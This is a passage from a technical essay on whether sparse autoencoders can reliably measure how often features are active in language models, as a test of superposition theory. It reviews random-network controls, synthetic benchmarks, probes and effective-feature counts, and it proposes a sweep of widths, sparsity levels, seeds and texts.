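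Some results could still count as evidence against the theory. Features that rarely occur together can share a dimension with little interference by pointing in opposite directions. Fragments of a split feature also rarely fire together, but they often point in similar directions. A researcher who treated them as separate features would find geometry that doesn't match the theory's prediction, so splitting doesn't always produce evidence for the theory.

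Even correct frequencies and importances might not be enough to predict the geometry. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studied small autoencoders whose features are words, and so are known without an SAE. In one model, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words to the chosen standard despite their overlap, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout. This fits the idea that frequency matters. Correlation matters too, because words that occur together can help to reconstruct one another. At one hidden-layer size, the directions for the months were already at right angles while those for Roman numerals still had an ordered structure. A test that used only frequency and importance could fail because it left out correlations.

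### How well the replies hold up

One reply is that an SAE can fail to reconstruct the activations. This is true at a limited width and L0, and it is the main reason the circularity argument doesn't make SAE evidence worthless. But it is hard to know how much error should count as failure. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE still returns a reconstruction when the features violate its assumptions, and in earlier examples SAEs reconstructed noise, or explained most of the variance while missing most of the true features. Interpreting a reconstruction score therefore requires control experiments on activations that lack the proposed structure. A high score also wouldn't show that the feature frequencies were right.

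SAE-based measures can at least produce results that the theory's supporters might not expect. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* measures superposition as the effective number of features divided by the number of neurons. In networks trained on algorithmic tasks, this ratio was at most about one, meaning no superposition, even though the method assumes that SAEs can undo superposition. In toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition, which is good evidence that it works when its assumptions hold. Whether they hold in a language model is part of the question, and the measure's absolute value still depends on the L1 coefficient.

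Bricken and colleagues offer a different defence. They trained their SAEs only to reconstruct activations, without using the latents' effects on the model's predictions, so those effects could serve as a separate check. This works fairly well for individual latents, because nothing in the training required a latent that fires on base64 text to make further base64 text more likely. The check is weaker for the dictionary as a whole. The model computes its later layers from the activation vector, so an accurate enough copy of the vector would preserve the predictions however the SAE had divided it up.

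Even for individual latents, the effects are evidence of what a latent does rather than how often a feature is active. Shi and colleagues distinguish evidence that changing a direction affects behaviour from evidence that the direction is one of the model's own. Changing a fragment of a feature can also affect behaviour, as changing the base64 digit latent did. This defence also isn't available for SAEs trained to preserve the model's output. Training on output alone may make the latents more relevant to behaviour, but Shi and colleagues report that it produced different latents with different random seeds.

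Supporters of the theory can also reply that SAE failures don't refute it, because absorption can arise without superposition. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) attributes absorption to the sparsity objective whenever features form a hierarchy. In the two-feature proof, the parent and child directions were at right angles, so superposition could not have caused the absorption. Dorrell's result on "dog" and "labrador" latents supports the same argument about splitting.

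This reply seems right, but it also means that a pattern can't count in favour of superposition if an SAE would produce it without superposition too. For example, absorption and composition both produce overlapping latent directions from features at right angles. Supporters can't treat overlap as a discovery about the model when it fits the theory and as an artefact when it doesn't, unless they have an independent way to tell the two apart.

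The same 2026 paper says that changing an SAE's size or sparsity doesn't resolve absorption. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that this is too strong, at least for embedding models. They found 114,762 parent-child pairs of latents in their widest SAE for one model, including chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns. Their theory also suggests why frequencies might stay the same across dictionaries when features form a hierarchy. If a child feature's value can exceed its parent's, the child latent can't fully absorb the parent's role, because the parent latent would sometimes need a negative value. Other dictionaries can then give the child a different direction, but each latent still fires on the same inputs, so the frequencies would be better determined than the directions. Nobody seems to have checked whether child features' values can exceed their parents' in language models.

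Peng and colleagues make the strongest reply to the circularity argument, because they derive predictions that an SAE could fail. One was that SAEs trained on different text should share many directions, which neither the width nor k forces them to do. Their directions overlapped by 26–59%, compared with at most 15% and typically about 1% for directions found by principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't assume sparsity.

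The theory's guarantees require an appropriate sparsity setting, so a failed prediction could be blamed on the setting. Peng and colleagues could test that explanation for the prefix "a" latent by raising k. In a language model, where nobody knows the right L0, a failed prediction would be harder to interpret. The predictions also concern which features a dictionary recovers, not how the model arranges them. Even if they all held for language models, they would not show whether frequency and importance determine which features share dimensions.

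## Measuring sparsity with controls, known answers and other methods

An SAE tends to return sparse latents whether or not the model has sparse features. To find out how much this matters, researchers have trained SAEs on data without features and on artificial data whose features they chose. Others have tried to measure sparsity without relying on an SAE's latents.

### Language models compared with random numbers

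An early attempt was that of Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. They used sparse coding, which learns a dictionary as an SAE does but has no encoder. Instead, an algorithm finds the coefficients for each activation vector by repeatedly picking the direction that best matches what remains of the vector and subtracting its contribution. They compared four measures of sparsity:

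- the number of non-zero coefficients per vector, which is the equivalent of L0
- the final training loss
- the average sum of the coefficients, divided by the average largest coefficient
- the training loss divided by λ times the average largest coefficient, which they call the normalised loss

The last two measures are equal when reconstruction is perfect. Both count a feature at full strength as one and a feature at half strength as a half. The normalised loss also includes a penalty for what the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

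Deng and colleagues tested the measures on artificial vectors with 256 dimensions and 1,024 features. Each active feature took a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so if *a* features were active on average, their values added up to about *a*/2, which the researchers treated as the correct answer. The normalised loss tracked this sum up to about 20, or roughly 40 active features, and then levelled off. The number of non-zero coefficients was too high, partly because even a perfect decomposition would have *a* of them, twice the target.

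Doubling the dictionary from 2,048 to 4,096 directions made little difference to the normalised loss. This is an advantage over mean firing frequency, which would have halved at constant L0. But the normalised loss stopped tracking the true value above a certain reading, and that limit depended on the setup. It was about 16 with the larger dictionary and about 32 when the data had twice as many features. The limit for a language model is unknown.

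The normalised loss also can't show how often any one feature is active. A value of 10 could come from ten features that are always fully active, or from a thousand that are each fully active on 1% of inputs.

Deng and colleagues used three kinds of control data that are not sparse sums of directions: Gaussian noise, noise with occasional huge vectors, and vectors whose entries are all plus or minus one. The normalised loss separated all three from the sparse data. The number of non-zero coefficients failed on the noise with huge vectors, and the plain training loss failed on the Gaussian noise.

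They then measured the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before any processing) of several small language models, including GPT-2 and BERT. The normalised loss was far below that of Gaussian noise. It was also low in every layer of four BERT models. It was lowest at the embeddings, rose in the middle layers and fell again near the end.

This is decent evidence that the vectors have structure that suits a sparse dictionary, but weaker evidence for the number of active features. In the embedding test, each vocabulary entry counted once, however often it occurs in text. In the BERT test, the researchers chose a different λ for each model so that the dictionary explained at least 98% of the variance, and a different target would have given different readings. The Gaussian noise was also an easy baseline because it varied equally in all directions, unlike language model activations.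 Noise with the same covariance as the activations would be a harder baseline.

Gao and colleagues compared how quickly an SAE's error falls with width on GPT-2 Small's activations and on Gaussian noise with the same number of dimensions, 768. With k = 32, the error on GPT-2 Small's activations fell roughly as the width to the power −0.26. On noise, the exponent was −0.04. If we ignore any floor below which the error can't fall, a tenfold increase in width removes about 45% of the error on GPT-2 but only 9% on noise. Extra latents therefore capture some structure in the language model's activations that is absent from noise.

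The comparison doesn't show whether they find new features or finer pieces of old ones. Gao and colleagues also suspect that activations contain components ranging from highly structured to pure noise. If so, an SAE that beats the Gaussian baseline overall could still have many latents that describe noise, and its frequency histogram would include them with the rest.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

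A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its activations make a more demanding control than random numbers. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of them. Some copies had the weights the models started with before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with noise of the same mean and variance, sometimes keeping the token embeddings.

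The researchers scored each latent by having a language model write an explanation of it, then testing how well the explanation predicted which tokens activated the latent. For the largest model, the scores from the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Scores fell close to chance only in another control, where a token got a new random embedding each time it appeared. The gap in scores between trained and randomised versions was wider for smaller models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one.

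Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that text is already sparse and a random network preserves that sparsity. If an input vector is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of feature values, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the features' directions but not z, so every feature keeps its frequency. The other explanation is that random networks make their inputs look sparser. When the researchers passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, an SAE could reconstruct the output almost as sparsely as it could when the inputs were truly sparse. They leave open which explanation matters more.

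A believable frequency distribution could come from a network that has learned nothing. These SAEs had k = 32 and 64 latents per dimension, so the mean firing frequency was 1/(2d) for a model with d dimensions, whether or not the model was trained. The shape of the distribution might not differ much between trained and randomised models either. Latents in the randomised models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, so their frequencies should roughly follow how often those tokens occur in text. A histogram from a trained model is therefore most informative where it differs from one for a randomised copy.

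The latents did differ in how specific they were. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, whereas in random models they stayed narrow. Latents from a trained model are also much more likely to reappear with a new seed, as the 96 GPT-2 runs described earlier showed.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model and randomised the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, restricting the training in three ways. In the first, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. In the third, the encoder directions stayed random, and training adjusted only the thresholds and the decoder.

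The second version came close to an ordinary SAE on every measure. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary SAE, and its latents were about as easy to explain. It was also as good at changing one fact about a subject, such as which country a city is in, without changing others.

But that version is much less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction at right angles to it, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training can therefore align each latent with a real feature far more closely than chance would.

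The two stricter versions are better controls, and they did worse. They explained about 60% of the variance and scored about 0.6 on the fact-editing test, compared with about 0.72 for the ordinary SAE. However, the version with random decoder directions and the ordinary SAE both scored 0.70 on sparse probing at an L0 of 225. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

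The version with random encoder directions is the most relevant to measuring frequency. Each of its latents fires when the activation vector's projection onto a random direction exceeds a learned threshold, so its frequency depends on the threshold and the distribution of the projections. About 30% of these latents had explanations that predicted their firing with more than 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Being able to describe a latent in words is therefore poor evidence that its firing frequency is the frequency of a feature.

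### Artificial data and board games

With artificial data, researchers can compare the measured frequencies with the true ones. Even then, a matching mean doesn't show that an SAE has recovered the true features. In the 3,200-feature experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, the width and target L0 matched the data, so features and latents had the same mean frequency, 0.625%. The BatchTopK SAE therefore had the correct mean even though it recovered only three features.

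*SynthSAEBench* is a more realistic test. Its 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, and their frequencies follow a power law from 40% of inputs down to about 0.05%. About two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a child can be active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Other features are correlated. The benchmark matches each latent to the feature with the most similar direction and uses F1 to score how well the latent detects it. F1 combines the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent fires on with the share of the latent's firings that are correct.

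The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. By the relation F = c · r / q from the Arabic example, the measured frequency of a latent with that score could be off by about 20% in either direction. It would be 18% too low if the latent fired on 80% of the feature's occurrences and 98% of its firings were correct, and 22% too high if those two figures were reversed. That would be accurate enough for many purposes, but the average covers only the features that latents happened to match. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, so at least three quarters of the features had no latent of their own.

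When the researchers made the features' values more variable, the latents' directions became more accurate, but their F1 fell because weak firings were hard to tell from interference. An SAE with the right directions may therefore still miscount features that often fire weakly.

Another design, the Matching Pursuit SAE, picks its active latents one at a time, choosing each to fit what the previous ones left over. It had the best reconstruction but poor F1. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved but its latents got worse, apparently because it was using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the data.

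The benchmark is the best available test of frequency measurement, but it leaves out the hardest cases. Its rarest features are hundreds of times more common than a latent that fires on one token in a million, and every feature is a single direction by construction. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how many features, how much correlation or how much hierarchy a realistic benchmark should have. They see it as a minimum test, because an SAE that fails when the theory's assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model.

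Board games let researchers study a real network and still check the answers, because a program can work out the state of the board after every move. Heap and colleagues report that Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a transformer trained on chess games than from one with random weights. The random-weight control therefore distinguished the trained network from the untrained one in chess, although it had failed to do so for language models.

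Heap and colleagues think this is because sparsity in language already corresponds to meaning, since a word like "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful. A useful chess concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others, needn't be rare. If they are right, chess is a fairer test of whether an SAE finds what a network has learned, but a worse guide to language, where much of the sparsity is already in the text. Also, a program can only count how often a property of the board holds, and the network may represent a different variable, as with the DNA latent that responds before the sequence begins.

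### Tokens and named concepts

Another approach is to study features whose frequency and geometry we can measure without an SAE. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, treat tokens as the features. We can count how often each token occurs, and a language model's output weights contain one direction per token.

They use a toy model to study how the loss falls as a network gets wider. With weak superposition, a network of m dimensions represents only the most frequent features, without interference, and drops the rest. If the i-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to i^−a, with a above 1, the total frequency of the dropped features, and so the loss, falls roughly as m^−(a−1). With a = 1.5, doubling the width would cut the loss by 29%.

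With strong superposition, the network represents all the features, and the loss comes from interference between them. The squared overlap between feature directions averages about 1/m, where m is the network's width, so doubling the width halves the loss for a wide range of frequency distributions. Liu and colleagues analysed four families of open language models and found that the models matched the strong superposition case.

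This avoids the circularity of testing the theory with an SAE, and it suggests that language models do give directions to rare tokens. The overlaps themselves are weaker evidence. If n directions of length one share m dimensions, their average squared cosine similarity must be at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. For 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions, that is 0.0013. Random directions have nearly the same average, so untrained output weights would show the same trend. The fit between the predicted and actual losses therefore has to carry most of the argument, and other mechanisms can also make loss fall as a power of width.

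The result is also weak evidence about the frequencies of features inside the model. In the strong case, the loss barely depends on the frequency distribution, so we can't infer that distribution from a good fit. Output weights have directions only for tokens, so a variable such as "this text is in Arabic script" has no entry of its own there, and its frequency could be quite different from that of any token.

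Supervised probes can measure such a variable if someone can name it. A researcher labels examples, trains a classifier on the activations, and counts how often the classifier fires on new text. On *SynthSAEBench*, probes for the 4,096 most common features had an average F1 of 0.974. They caught 96.8% of occurrences, and 98.0% of their firings were correct, which implies frequencies within about 1% of the truth on average. The probes did much better than any of the SAEs, but they were trained on the true labels.

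Probes measure the frequency of rare concepts less reliably. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in 100,000, and a probe catches every case but also fires by mistake on one token in 10,000. The measured frequency would be about 11 times the true one. Researchers can correct for this if they know the rate of mistakes, but a small error in that rate would cause a large error in the corrected frequency.

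Probing also requires a list of concepts. Gao and colleagues collected 61 tasks to check whether SAEs find the features people would expect, such as whether text is in Spanish, is in base64, or is about an athlete. They acknowledge that this relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Sixty-one frequencies are too few to show the shape of a distribution that may cover millions of features, and people tend to think of common features first. Shi and colleagues place a successful probe near the weak end of their scale of evidence, because it shows that the activations contain a property but not that the model uses it. Probes are probably most useful for checking an SAE on a few concepts, as in the first-letter study of absorption.

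### Counts of effective features

If individual frequencies depend on width, a summary of the whole dictionary might depend on it less. One candidate is the entropy-based effective number of features from *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. It equals n when n latents have equal shares of the total activation. The measure is attractive because latents with tiny shares add little to it.

Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 latents with equal shares of the activation, and a wider one adds 10,000 rare latents that together account for 5% of it. The number of latents grows elevenfold, so at a constant L0 the mean firing frequency falls elevenfold. The effective number of features, however, rises only from 1,000 to about 1,370. The participation ratio, a related count that neuroscientists often use, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, and it would rise only to about 1,110.

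So the measure mostly removes the effect of adding rare latents, but not the effect of splitting, which can still multiply the effective number.

A more basic problem is that the effective number of features doesn't measure how often each feature is active, which is the kind of sparsity that matters in superposition theory. A network with 100 equally strong features scores 100 whether each is active on 1% of inputs or on 50%, because the calculation uses only each feature's share of the total. In the toy models, those two networks would have very different geometry.

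The measure is more useful for comparing networks under the same SAE settings. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* found that the effective number of features fell when researchers trained networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. It also fell sharply when a network stopped memorising its training examples and began to generalise. A bias in the SAE could cancel out in such comparisons if it affects both networks equally.

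### Applying an SAE to new text

Firing frequencies can also be misleading because the SAE no longer fits the activations. A quick way to check for this is Dorrell's rule that no latent should fire only when another latent fires. The GPT-2 Small SAE broke this rule on French, German and code, but satisfied it on English Wikipedia and two other broad collections of text.

In one example, a latent responds to islands and beaches on web text while another responds to stray spaces, and the two never fire together. On Python code, the first fires inside nested indentation and the second fires on indentation in general, so the second is active whenever the first is. Someone who measured the first latent's frequency on a corpus with a lot of code would be measuring the frequency of indentation, but might report it as the frequency of islands.

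Frequencies can change even more when an SAE is applied to a layer other than its own. Dorrell applied the layer 8 SAE to other layers on the same text. One latent fired on 6–38% of tokens near the start of a text at layer 8, depending on position, but on all of them at layer 6. Another fired on 1–3% of tokens at layer 8 and 84–99% at layer 10.

The rule doesn't detect every failure. At layer 10, the SAE's reconstruction was worse than always predicting the average activation, but only three pairs of latents broke the rule. At layer 7, no pair broke it, although the SAE failed to explain 30% of the variance, about double the share at layer 8. Dorrell's second condition, which concerns what the dictionary leaves unreconstructed, gave different results. The SAE met it on French and German but narrowly failed it on code. A violation is therefore a good reason to distrust frequencies on a new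 text, but passing both checks is only weak evidence that the frequencies are right.

### The sweep behind a frequency claim

None of these methods can replace an SAE for measuring the frequencies of features that nobody has named. The best option for now is to measure a frequency under many settings and report how much it changes. A single curve of reconstruction error against sparsity won't identify the right setting. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) varied the L1 coefficient and found a smooth tradeoff with no bend. The paper describes this as some evidence against a single correct sparse decomposition, but says that confirming this would need many more experiments. The evidence is weak because SAEs with too low an L0 can reconstruct well by mixing features, which could hide a bend.

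A sweep should cover at least the following:

| What to vary | Reasonable minimum | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Three widths, each several times the last | Number of live latents, and the share of tokens on which any latent in the matching group fires |
| L0 | Three values, including one well above 100 | The same share, with missed and false firings where labels exist |
| Seed | Three runs per setting | How many runs contain the latent or group, and the range of its frequency |
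| Text | Two collections for training and two for measuring | The frequency for each combination |

Tracking the whole matching group, rather than only the most similar latent, avoids mistaking splitting or absorption for a change in frequency. Each figure should also be reported with its activation cutoff and the number of firings it is based on.

The first three rows require 27 SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train an SAE with 73,728 latents on 500 million tokens. At that rate, training all 27 on one processor would take about two weeks, or four weeks with a second training text, and wider SAEs would take longer. That much training is practical for a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, but not for SAEs with tens of millions of latents, so claims about those may have to rest on fewer runs.

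Running part of the sweep on a randomised copy of the model would show which frequencies come from the text alone. How much variation across the sweep is acceptable depends on the claim. In the toy model with five features in a pentagon, a feature lost its direction once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others. If a measured frequency varies by more than that factor across the sweep, we can't tell from it which side of such a threshold the feature is on.
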